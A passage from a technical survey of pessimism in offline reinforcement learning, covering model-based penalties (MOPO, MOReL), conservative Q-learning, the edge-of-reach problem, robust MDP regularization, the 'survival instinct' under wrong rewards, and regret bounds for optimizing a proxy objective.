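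This penalty is large. If rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99, then λ is 99, and a distance of only 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward. The distance is also unknown. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict a normal distribution over next states, use the largest standard deviation among them as u, and tune λ. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in such methods as typically coming from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the environment. Yu and colleagues deliberately include both, so an action with random outcomes would still be penalized even if the log contained a million examples of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) adapts the method to a different policy optimizer and penalizes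 only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard threshold instead. It trains four networks to predict the next state. If any two predictions differ by more than the threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the simulator sends the agent to an extra state, HALT, which it can never leave and where it collects −κ at every step. In the paper's theory, κ is the size of the largest possible reward or loss, so HALT is as bad as anything in the real environment could be. Every unknown state and action is therefore treated as the worst case, even where the model is accurate but the agent cannot confirm it.

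Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty is more flexible than HALT, because it lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the run at the first uncertain step. However, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh a graded penalty.

A learned model lets a policy go beyond the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run to train a policy to jump. The policy scored 4,017 on the new reward, while the best recorded run scored 1,809. In a second test, they used recordings of a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead to train a policy to run at a 30-degree angle. This policy scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run. The same procedure without the penalty scored 14.

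The size of the punishment matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but gives it a reward of zero. That deters the agent only if it can expect more than zero elsewhere. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending the run at zero would be the best result, and the agent would seek out poorly covered actions. Maximin over rewards has the same weakness because it also depends on where the zero point lies.

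### Caution without a model

Other methods learn the value function directly from the log. They adjust Q(s, a) towards the recorded reward plus γ times the estimated value of taking the new policy's action in the next state, s′. Using one estimate to update another is called *bootstrapping*. It causes trouble offline because the log may not contain the new policy's action at s′, in which case no recorded outcome corrects that action's estimated value.

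*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pushes such estimates down during training. In outline, the method minimizes

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions) + (bootstrapping error)

The first part lowers the value of actions that the new policy favours and raises the value of actions in the log. If the two policies behave alike, these pushes cancel. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the net reduction in a state's value when the networks make no approximation errors. Up to the multiplier α, it is

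sum over a of (π(a|s) − π_β(a|s))² / π_β(a|s)

where π is the new policy and π_β the behaviour policy that produced the log. For a new policy that always takes an action which the behaviour policy took a fraction p of the time, the sum comes to 1/p − 1. That is 9 for an action with a share of 10% and 99 for one with a share of 1%.

Unlike b(a), this expression doesn't contain the number of observations. An action that makes up 1% of the log gets the same penalty whether the log has a thousand entries or a hundred million, unless the designer lowers α for the larger log. Conservative Q-learning therefore penalises departures from the behaviour policy rather than scarcity of data, though the two often occur together.

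*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) leaves the value estimates alone and restrains the policy. Its method, TD3+BC, adds one behaviour-cloning term to TD3, an algorithm that trains one set of networks to estimate values and another network to choose actions. As *SelfBC* (2024) sets it out, the policy maximizes the average over the log of

α Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action. Suppose that around a the estimated value rises by g for each unit of change in the action. The maximum then lies at π(s) = a + αg/2. The policy moves away from the log in the direction of higher value, by a distance proportional to the slope. A wildly steep estimate could still drag it a long way, although TD3+BC limits this by rescaling the value term.

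Minimising the squared distance can favour an action that appears nowhere in the log. If half the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, driving straight at it has the smallest average squared distance from their actions. Related methods measure closeness differently. BEAR, which Yu and colleagues compare with their own method, requires only that the policy choose among actions the behaviour policy takes, without matching their frequencies.

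*Bellman-consistent pessimism* takes the worst case over whole value functions. For each policy, it considers every value function in a class the designer specifies that satisfies the bootstrapping equation on the logged transitions up to a small error. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value any of these functions gives, then picks the policy with the highest score.

The advantage is that the worst case must be self-consistent. Suppose a log shows that one of two corridors on a route is slippery, which lowers the route's value by 3 points, but not which one. Separate penalties for each corridor would subtract 6 points. A value function that fits the log can subtract only 3, because it can't treat both corridors as slippery. The disadvantage is that this worst case is harder to compute, since every candidate policy has its own set of value functions to search. The per-trajectory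 minimum in inverse reward design has the same advantage over the per-step minimum, and a similar disadvantage.

### Is it the dynamics that are uncertain?

These methods all guard against gaps in a dataset, but they place the uncertainty in different parts of the problem.

| Method | Where the caution enters | What it treats as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound, single choice | Estimated reward | The average reward of each action |
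| Pessimistic value iteration | Value estimate at each step | Rewards and transitions together |
| MOPO | Simulated reward | The model's prediction of the next state |
| MOReL | Simulated transition to HALT | The model's prediction of the next state |
| Conservative Q-learning | Training of the value function | The worth of actions the behaviour policy seldom took |
| TD3+BC | Training of the policy | Nothing explicitly: any distance from the log counts as a risk |
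| Bellman-consistent pessimism | Choice of value function | Which value function is the right one, given the log |

Many of the other methods follow the lower confidence bound for a single choice, although a single choice has no dynamics. Only MOPO and MOReL are pessimistic about dynamics in the strict sense. Their theory assumes the reward is known, but *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a variant of MOReL that learns the reward from the logged data too.

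Even for these two, the label is doubtful. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual training procedure but replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. All the penalties on dynamics then fall to zero, because a perfect model has no errors to penalize. According to the theory of Yu and colleagues, an agent with no model error should find the optimal policy.

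Sims and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated bodies that run, hop and walk. The first column of scores is for MOBILE, a leading method with a penalty on dynamics. The second column shows scores without the penalty, and it applies to MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL because they reduce to the same procedure once their penalties are removed. RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

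| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
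| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

When the penalty methods were given the true dynamics, their scores fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets and dropped by more than 20 points on two others. Their average score fell from 97 to 39.

The cause is the length of the simulated runs. The theory assumes full-length runs, but errors in a learned model accumulate, so practical methods start each run from a logged state and stop it after a few steps. Suppose all the logged positions lie in one corridor, runs last five steps, and the nearest logged position is exactly five steps from a storeroom. Some runs end in the storeroom, but none continues from there. Training therefore uses the storeroom's estimated value to update the position before it, but never updates the storeroom's own value. If the network's initial estimate for the storeroom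 happens to be high, nothing corrects it, and the policy learns to head there.

Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. When γ is 0.99, 96% of an error in the value of one of these states carries back to the state four steps earlier. Training then steers the policy toward the states with the largest overestimates, which raises the estimates further.

Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. On a Walker2d dataset, the unprotected procedure also failed with a learned model, and value estimates grew beyond ten billion. For overoptimistic errors in the model to be responsible, the simulated rewards would have to be about a hundred million per step, but they were about 4, the same as the true rewards. Sims and colleagues also built a small test in which an agent moves on a plane, with exact dynamics and runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent ignored the reward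 and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach point. When they supplied correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, moves the pessimism from the dynamics to the values. It trains N value networks, ten for nearly all the datasets, and updates each of them towards

r + γ × min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

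Where the networks have had training data, their estimates are close, and taking the minimum lowers the value only a little. At edge-of-reach states they have had none, so their estimates differ more and the minimum keeps the value low. Model-free methods had already used the same minimum, but in those methods it penalizes every action unlike the logged ones. In simulated runs the new policy chooses the actions, so the networks are trained on them and the penalty falls mainly on edge-of-reach states. RAVL averaged 96 with the true dynamics and 94 with the learned model, though Sims and colleagues retuned one of its settings for the true dynamics. The penalty methods had no equivalent setting, because their penalty is zero under the true dynamics and scaling it has no effect.

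Penalties on dynamics work with a learned model because states far from the log are both harder to predict and more likely to lie at the edge of reach, so penalizing hard-to-predict states also penalizes some edge-of-reach states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets, which is enough for some protection but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The finding depends on the benchmark, because learned models of these simulated bodies are very accurate over short runs. On harder tasks, where the agent sees only images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on dynamics alongside RAVL because it improved the results. An agent with a poor model and short runs needs protection from both the model's errors and the value errors that arise at the edge of reach.

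### When the uncertain outcomes are equally good

A penalty on the reward can also be the wrong size when the dynamics really are uncertain. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, point out that several candidate predictions may lead to equally good states. Suppose a robot pushes through a swing door and might end up on either side of a desk, and both positions are worth 10 points. The predictions differ by a metre, so MOPO subtracts a large penalty and MOReL may send the robot to HALT, although it doesn't matter which side the robot ends up on. The penalty can also be too small, as at the top of a staircase, where the predictions differ by only a few centimetres but the difference determines whether the robot falls.

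The derivation of MOPO loses information when it replaces the exact error G with an upper bound. G compares the *values* of the predicted and the true next state, and it is zero at the desk. The upper bound c × u uses only the distance between the predictions, multiplied by the largest difference in value possible between any two states.

Guo and colleagues put the values back. They start from a belief, a probability distribution over possible transitions. At each step they draw N transitions from it, rank them by the estimated value of what follows, and continue with the k-th worst:

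Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over draws of (k-th lowest expected value of the next state)

At the swing door all the draws are worth 10, so the robot loses nothing by being uncertain. With N = k = 1, the method uses the belief unchanged. Raising N or lowering k makes it more pessimistic. Guo and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to ordinary planning with a reweighted belief, which they call the *pessimism-modulated dynamics belief*. The reweighting gives the most weight to transitions at the quantile (k − 1)/(N − 1), counting from the worst.

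With its standard setting of N = 10 and k = 2, the method averaged 88.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, against 65.1 for MOReL. The two methods also train policies differently, so the gap doesn't reflect miscalibrated penalties alone. With the true dynamics, all ten draws would be identical and the pessimism would vanish, just as the penalties did. The method therefore doesn't itself protect against untrained values at the end of short runs.

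The same setting gives little weight to rare disasters. Suppose the belief gives a 10% probability that an action leads to disaster and 90% that it is safe. The second-worst of ten draws is a disaster whenever at least two of them are, which happens 26% of the time, so the method more than doubles the weight of the bad outcome. If the probability of disaster is 1%, its weight is 0.4%, less than an agent that averaged would give it. With k = 1, the weight would be 9.6%. The belief in their experiments consists of the predictions of a set of trained networks, so a disaster that none of the networks predicts has no weight under any setting.

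## What each kind of caution catches and misses

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose one of three routes, and its log records a reward between 0 and 1 for each past trip. Route A averaged 0.5 over 400 trips, route B averaged 0.9 over only 4, and route C averaged 0.8 over 400. Route C crosses a patch of bare soil that the designer never considered when writing the reward. If nothing grows there, the route's true worth is the recorded 0.8, but if somebody has planted seedlings, it is −5 because every trip destroys some of them.

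With a 5% risk of error spread over the three routes, the penalty for scarce data is √(ln(2·3/0.05)/(2N)), where N is the number of trips. The penalty is 0.08 for 400 trips and 0.77 for 4. The table gives each route's score under each kind of caution.

| Route | Trips | Average recorded reward | Coverage pessimism | Objective pessimism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
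| B | 4 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| C | 400 | 0.8 | 0.72 | −5 | −5.08 |

Coverage pessimism picks C, the route that may destroy the seedlings, because 400 trips have measured its recorded reward accurately. Objective pessimism picks B on the strength of four trips. If B's true average is 0.2, the robot would have done better on A. Minimax regret over the two possible rewards picks B too. (The two rewards agree about A and B, so they share a zero point and their worst cases are comparable.)

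A robot that applies both kinds of caution picks A. It avoids both dangers, but if B is as good as it looked, the robot gives up 0.4 on every trip. Seven more trips on B with the same average would raise B's lower bound to 0.43, and the robot would switch to B. A million more trips on C would shrink its penalty to almost nothing but would not change the −5, because the robot can settle that doubt only if somebody tells it what is growing in the soil.

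### Too few samples, or the wrong reward

Both doubts are about reward, so it helps to separate them. For any action, let r* be its average reward by the designer's real wishes, r̃ the average of the reward as written, and r̂ the average in the log. The total error is then

r* − r̂ = (r* − r̃) + (r̃ − r̂)

The first bracket is misspecification, which doesn't depend on the number of logged trips. The second is sampling error, which shrinks as more trips are logged. For route B, the first bracket is zero and the second may be as large as 0.77. For route C, the first is either zero or −5.8, and the second is at most about 0.08.

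The coverage penalty is an upper bound on only the second bracket. A small penalty therefore doesn't show that the robot will act competently, because the first bracket could still be large.

Objective pessimism, by contrast, doesn't guard against scarce data about outcomes. The planner in Lavaland had a correct model of where each move would lead, so it didn't need to estimate outcomes from data. Applying the same worst-case rule to logged data without any correction for sampling gives an estimate from four lucky trips as much weight as one from 400 ordinary trips.

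### Where each doubt enters a plan

Research on robust planning distinguishes precisely between uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the planner has an estimated model and a set of alternatives around it, and looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that this is equivalent to ordinary planning with an extra term subtracted. The term depends only on the policy when only the reward is uncertain, but also on the value function when the transitions are uncertain.

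Take one state, and suppose the errors in the rewards of its actions share a budget: the square root of the sum of their squares is at most α. An adversary who knows the policy will spend this budget on the actions that the policy takes most often. The most it can subtract from the expected reward is

α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √(sum of the squared action probabilities)

With two actions, a policy that always takes the same one has ‖π‖ = 1, and a policy that tosses a coin has ‖π‖ = 0.71. Suppose the estimated rewards are 1 and 0.8, and α is 1. Always taking the better action has a worst case of 1 − 1 = 0, while tossing a coin has a worst case of 0.9 − 0.71 = 0.19. Uncertainty about rewards therefore makes the planner randomize between the actions. A term like α‖π‖, which favours some policies over others regardless of the estimated rewards, is called a *regularizer*.

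Whether hedging helps depends on the shape of the set. If each action has its own error bound, hedging doesn't help, and the planner subtracts a fixed amount from each action's reward. The coverage penalty b(a) has this form. The calculation is therefore the same for scarce reward samples and a misspecified reward, although only the bound for scarce samples can come from a count of trips.

An error in a reward affects the total only where the agent collects that reward. An error in a transition sends the agent somewhere else, so its cost depends on what the other places are worth. With an error budget β for the transitions out of a state, the term that Derman and colleagues derive becomes

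(α + γβ‖v‖) × ‖π‖

where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of all the states. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, found an unrealistic assumption in this formula. Probabilities must add up to one, so an error that makes one next state likelier must make others less likely. Once they impose this condition, ‖v‖ gives way to a measure of how far the values spread around their average.

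The correction removes a penalty for uncertainty that cannot hurt the agent. Suppose there are four possible next states, each worth 10. Then ‖v‖ is 20, so the original formula subtracts a penalty, but the spread is zero, so the corrected penalty is zero. If two of the states are worth 0 and two are worth 20, the spread is 20, and which one comes next matters a great deal. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises ‖v‖ in the first case but leaves the spread unchanged, so the corrected penalty also doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point. This is consistent with the example of the robot at the swing door, where uncertainty between two equally good outcomes should carry no penalty.

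These equivalences make robust planning much faster. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) evaluated one policy on a five-by-five grid using both regularization and a worst-case search. The two methods gave the same values, but regularization took 0.02 seconds and the search took 54.8 seconds. However, the proof requires small transition errors. With 100 states and γ at 0.99, the budget β must stay below about 0.001.

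The uncertainty sets so far are defined separately for each state. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) let the reward errors in all states share one budget. The resulting regularizer grows as the agent concentrates its time on fewer states and actions. An agent that divides its time equally among four state-action pairs loses half as much in the worst case as one that stays with a single pair. Treating each state separately gives the adversary a new budget at every step, which Gadot and colleagues warn could keep a self-driving car from approaching its destination. The per-step minimum in inverse reward design is conservative for the same reason.

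The distinction between the two kinds of caution is less clear for one standard regularizer. Many offline methods penalize a policy for departing from the behaviour policy, often by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Derman and colleagues show that this penalty is also a worst case over rewards. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability d and the new policy takes it with probability π, the adversary may lower that action's reward by ln(π/d). Staying close to the log therefore protects against wrong rewards, at least against errors on actions that the log seldom contains.

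For the delivery robot, this kind of caution applies the larger reduction to the wrong route. Only 4 of the 804 logged trips use B, so the reduction for a policy that always takes B is 5.3, although nobody doubts what B's reward means. About half the trips use C, so the reduction for always taking C is only 0.7, even though the true shortfall may be 5.8.

### Training on the wrong reward

Coverage pessimism can sometimes protect against a wrong objective. It doesn't in this example because the log contains 400 trips over the soil. If earlier drivers had known about the seedlings and mostly kept off, the log might contain only 4 trips on C. The lower bound for C would then be 0.03, and the robot would take A without any information about plants.

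Li, Misra and colleagues found this kind of protection on a large scale in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the recorded rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, with a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or with the negative of the true reward, which rewarded the agent for failing. They then trained agents on the altered datasets and scored them by the true reward.

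In the experiment, the team used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and PSPI comes from the work on Bellman-consistent pessimism. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts actions from a target return and uses no pessimism.

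The table gives ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL datasets. "Log" is the average score of the recorded runs.

| Dataset | Log | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
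| Walker2d, mixed | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, agents trained on a wrong reward scored higher than the agent trained on the true one. They also scored far above both the logged data and a policy cloned from it, so imitation can't fully explain the result. The true reward in Hopper gives a point for every step the body stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An agent trained on the negative of this reward should learn to fall over immediately, but it hopped forward and scored 91.5.

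On HalfCheetah, by contrast, agents trained with the wrong rewards scored about the same as the logged data or the cloned policy on most datasets, and much lower than either on the medium-expert data. On the mixed datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies, agents trained with the wrong rewards still easily beat imitation but scored well below those trained with the true reward.

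Two design choices make the results look better than they should. The team tuned each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and altered reward, choosing the setting that scored best on the true reward. A designer with a wrong reward and no access to the true one could not do this. The tuning also used only two runs per setting, which made it unreliable. PSPI with random rewards on Hopper's medium-expert data scored 101 during tuning but 59 over the ten final runs.

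Li and colleagues' other choice was to delete the steps at which the body falls from the Hopper and Walker2d logs with altered rewards. They also ran a control with the true reward and the same steps deleted. In that control, ATAC and PSPI mostly scored about as well as before, but conservative Q-learning did badly, which suggests that the deletion caused most of its failure with wrong rewards. On the medium Walker2d data, it scored 81 with the true reward and the falls kept, 2 with the true reward and the falls deleted, and between 1 and 15 with wrong rewards and the falls deleted.

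### Why the agent kept hopping

A pessimistic agent assumes that anything outside the log is bad. If the penalty is large enough, this assumption outweighs any reward in the log. Suppose recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The worst possible return inside the log is −1 per step forever, which totals −100 after discounting. If the agent values leaving the log at −2 per step forever, or −200, it will prefer to stay whatever the recorded rewards are.

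Li and colleagues call this incentive the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint that nobody wrote down:

maximize the return under the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the states and actions in the log

The proof covers ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL, among others. The value assigned to leaving has to be this low because an agent with a negated reward would otherwise prefer to leave, as it would if leaving led to an absorbing state worth zero.

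In Hopper, a recorded run ends when the body falls. With the falls deleted from the log, a toppling body soon reaches a state with no recorded next step, so an agent can remain in states the log covers for long only by staying upright. The medium recordings averaged 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards lasted at least 998. Behaviour cloning lasted 541, because it chooses familiar actions one at a time without checking whether they lead to states with recorded next steps.

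A small grid world shows the same effect. The goal is to reach a key and avoid lava, and the logged data comes from poor policies. Runs that touched lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest runs in the data were the successful ones. An agent therefore had to go to the key to stay within the logged data. Pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

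Survival is useful only if the policies that survive are also good. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. A dataset has it, for a given set of possible wrong rewards, if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem under any of those rewards satisfies

(true return of the best policy) − (true return of this policy) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Data from an optimal policy have it, because acting optimally is then the only way to stay in the log. That accounts for the expert datasets, where ATAC's score hardly changed with the reward. Data in which longer runs are better runs have it too, and this is common where somebody stops a run when things go wrong.

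HalfCheetah never falls, and all its recorded runs last exactly 1,000 steps, so an agent can survive by copying a slow run as easily as a fast one. The medium-expert data contain runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and the negated reward favours the slow ones.

One can estimate the bias by training with each wrong reward, taking the worst true score, and dividing the best possible score by the difference between the two. If the best possible score is 100, the estimate is about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the medium HalfCheetah data. But the calculation requires the true reward, so a designer who doesn't know how the reward is wrong cannot use it to find out whether a log will compensate for the error.

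The Meta-World results show how information about the goal can be implicit in a log. Each dataset contained 110 runs, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that a run ended when the arm succeeded, and the algorithm treated success as lasting for ever. Failed runs timed out after 500 steps. In a peg-insertion task, behaviour cloning succeeded on new goals 58% of the time, compared with 82% for ATAC with the true reward and 92% for ATAC with the negated reward. In a drawer-opening task, the success rates were 88% for cloning, 72% for ATAC with the true reward, and 35% for ATAC with zero reward.

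In the original version of these tasks, every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and Li and colleagues say that such data have no positive bias in general. The agents trained on a negated reward had therefore still received a correct signal about success from where the recordings stopped.

### Correct reward or good data

Li and colleagues show that offline reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have positive bias, a corollary of their main theorem that they call *double robustness*. The log must also cover everything that the best policy does, the dataset must be large, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The theory doesn't account for how hard it may be to find a surviving policy in practice. The corollary gives no guarantee when the reward is wrong and the data lack positive bias. Both are true of the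 delivery robot's log if the soil contains seedlings, because route C is well covered, survives as well as route A, and has the wrong reward.

A second corollary is that if the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states, whatever the reward. The log can come from unsafe policies if someone deletes the unsafe steps afterwards.

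Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots must do a task while avoiding hazards. They deleted every step that carried a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI with the ordinary task reward and no other safety measure. They compared both with the best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset, which was given the full data and a limit on acceptable safety cost.

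ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6, compared with 7 for the specialized algorithms. ATAC's result is good for such a simple method, though it earned less reward than the specialized algorithm on 11 of the 16. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Li and colleagues, who describe the results as preliminary, suspect that those datasets make it hard to learn a safe policy, since the other algorithms struggled there too.

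Deleting unsafe steps requires knowing which ones are unsafe. The experiment had a cost label on every step, so it shows how to use knowledge of harm that the designer already has. A designer who had never thought about seedlings would not have deleted the trips across the soil. One practical advantage of the filter over a penalty in the reward is that the designer only has to recognize the damage, without deciding how many points a crushed seedling should subtract.

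### When more data make things worse

Researchers usually want offline datasets to be as varied as possible, because wide coverage lets an agent find better policies. But if coverage pessimism protects against a wrong reward only by keeping the agent near good behaviour, wider coverage weakens that protection.

The three routes are an example of this. With 4 trips on C, the robot takes A. Each further trip on C makes the estimate of its recorded reward more accurate, so if the trips keep averaging 0.8, C's lower bound overtakes A's at the seventeenth trip, and the robot starts driving across the soil.

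The same thing happened in Hopper. With the true reward, ATAC's score rose from 85 on the medium data to 102 on the more varied mixed data. With the negated reward, it fell from 92 to 48. Between the same two datasets, PSPI gained 7 points with the true reward and lost 58 with the negated one. The datasets also differ in quality, with average recorded runs scoring 44 in one and 15 in the other, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. But the theory does predict the direction of the change, because when there are more ways to stay within the logged data, the reward has more influence over which one the agent learns.

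A designer who trusts the reward should therefore want varied data, while one who doubts it has a reason to prefer a narrow log of good behaviour. The narrow log will give a somewhat lower return if the reward turns out to be right, and the behaviour it records must actually be good. Li and colleagues warn that data bias may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. If the recorded decisions contain racial or gender bias, an agent with a survival instinct will tend to preserve that bias, and relabelling the data with a fairer reward may not remove it.

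### Benchmarks that barely test the reward

Two years before the experiments of Li and colleagues, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that replacing all the rewards in many standard offline datasets with zeros or a constant gave results similar to or better than those with the true rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown give the full comparison in a later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They wanted to test methods that learn a reward from people's choices between recorded behaviours, and a dataset is no use for that if an agent can do well on it without any reward.

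Shin and colleagues trained agents on 17 D4RL tasks using the advantage-weighted regression algorithm. For each task, they compared the score from training on the true reward with the scores from three alternatives: replacing every reward with the average, replacing every reward with zero, and acting at random. They then calculated the gap between the true-reward score and the best alternative as a percentage of the gap between the true-reward score and the worst alternative. This percentage was below 5% on 10 of the 17 tasks.

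The reward mattered in tasks with varied data. In a medium-sized maze, where the logged data came from an agent travelling between random points, the true reward gave a score of 135 and the constant rewards gave 31 and 35. The remaining gap was 86% in the maze and 58% in a simulated traffic merge.

Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance on expert data, and they prove that their algorithm with zero reward is just behaviour cloning. Their own figures support the first claim less well than they suggest. On HalfCheetah's expert data, the agent with the true reward had a return of only 468, compared with 4,096 on the medium data. The agent with zero reward had a return of 493, so the returns were similar, but neither agent had learned to run like an expert. The later results for ATAC are better evidence because those agents reached expert scores with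 every reward.

Some of Shin and colleagues' new tasks show that the reward can strongly affect behaviour when the logged data are varied. They recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole, each 200 steps long, and used rewards learned from comparisons to train separate agents to spin the pole clockwise and counter-clockwise. The random runs contained about 72 steps of spinning in each direction. The trained agents spun the pole for 128 steps clockwise and 190 counter-clockwise. Reversing the goal therefore reversed the behaviour, whereas reversing the reward on the medium Hopper data had changed very little.

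Later work has changed how researchers test learned rewards. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets from Meta-World and a second set of control tasks because agents trained on completely wrong rewards could do well on the old ones. On many of the new tasks, existing methods failed even with a large number of human-style comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adds two reference scores to every offline task, one for an agent trained on the true reward and one for an agent trained on zeros. On most tasks, these are the upper and lower limits for a learned reward. Where the two are close together, a high score is weak evidence that the agent has learned what people want.

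## What the theorems promise and what they leave out

Unlike an experimental result, a theorem about pessimism holds for every dataset that meets its assumptions. Much of the theory rests on one inequality, which Buckman and colleagues proved for cases where we want to maximize one quantity but have to maximize a stand-in, or *proxy*, instead.

### The price of optimizing a proxy

Let f(x) be the true worth of option x and f̂(x) its score under the proxy. Let x* be the option with the highest true worth and x̂ the option with the highest score. The regret is f(x*) − f(x̂). For any option x, adding and subtracting the same terms gives

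f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The second bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest score. The third is the overestimate of x̂, which can't exceed the largest overestimate of any option. Splitting the first bracket in two and choosing the x that makes it smallest gives the bound:

regret ≤ min over x of ( [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] ) + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

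The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't badly underestimate, so underestimating the others does little harm. The second is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overestimate any option, so a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. The bound can be exact. For example, if two options are truly worth 0 and 1 and the proxy scores both at 1, the worse one may be chosen, and then the regret and the bound are both 1.

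Suppose a log covers one policy so well that the agent estimates its return of 0.7 almost exactly. The log doesn't cover another 1,000 policies, each with a true return of 0.2, and the agent's estimates of their returns have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, 48 of these estimates exceed 0.7, and the highest averages 1.17. The agent will almost certainly pick one of the uncovered policies, for a regret of 0.5, and more data on the covered policy wouldn't prevent this. In the bound, the largest overestimate averages 0.97 and the first term averages 0.7 − 1.17 = −0.47, so their sum averages 0.5, which equals the regret.

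Pessimism works on the overestimates. Suppose the agent has a margin m(π) that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in its estimate for every policy π at once. It subtracts α × m(π) from each estimate, where α runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1. The scores can then be too high by at most (1 − α)m(π) and too low by at most (1 + α)m(π). If J(π) is the true return of π and π* is the best policy, the bound becomes

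regret ≤ min over π of ( [J(π*) − J(π)] + (1 + α) m(π) ) + (1 − α) × (largest m(π) of any policy)

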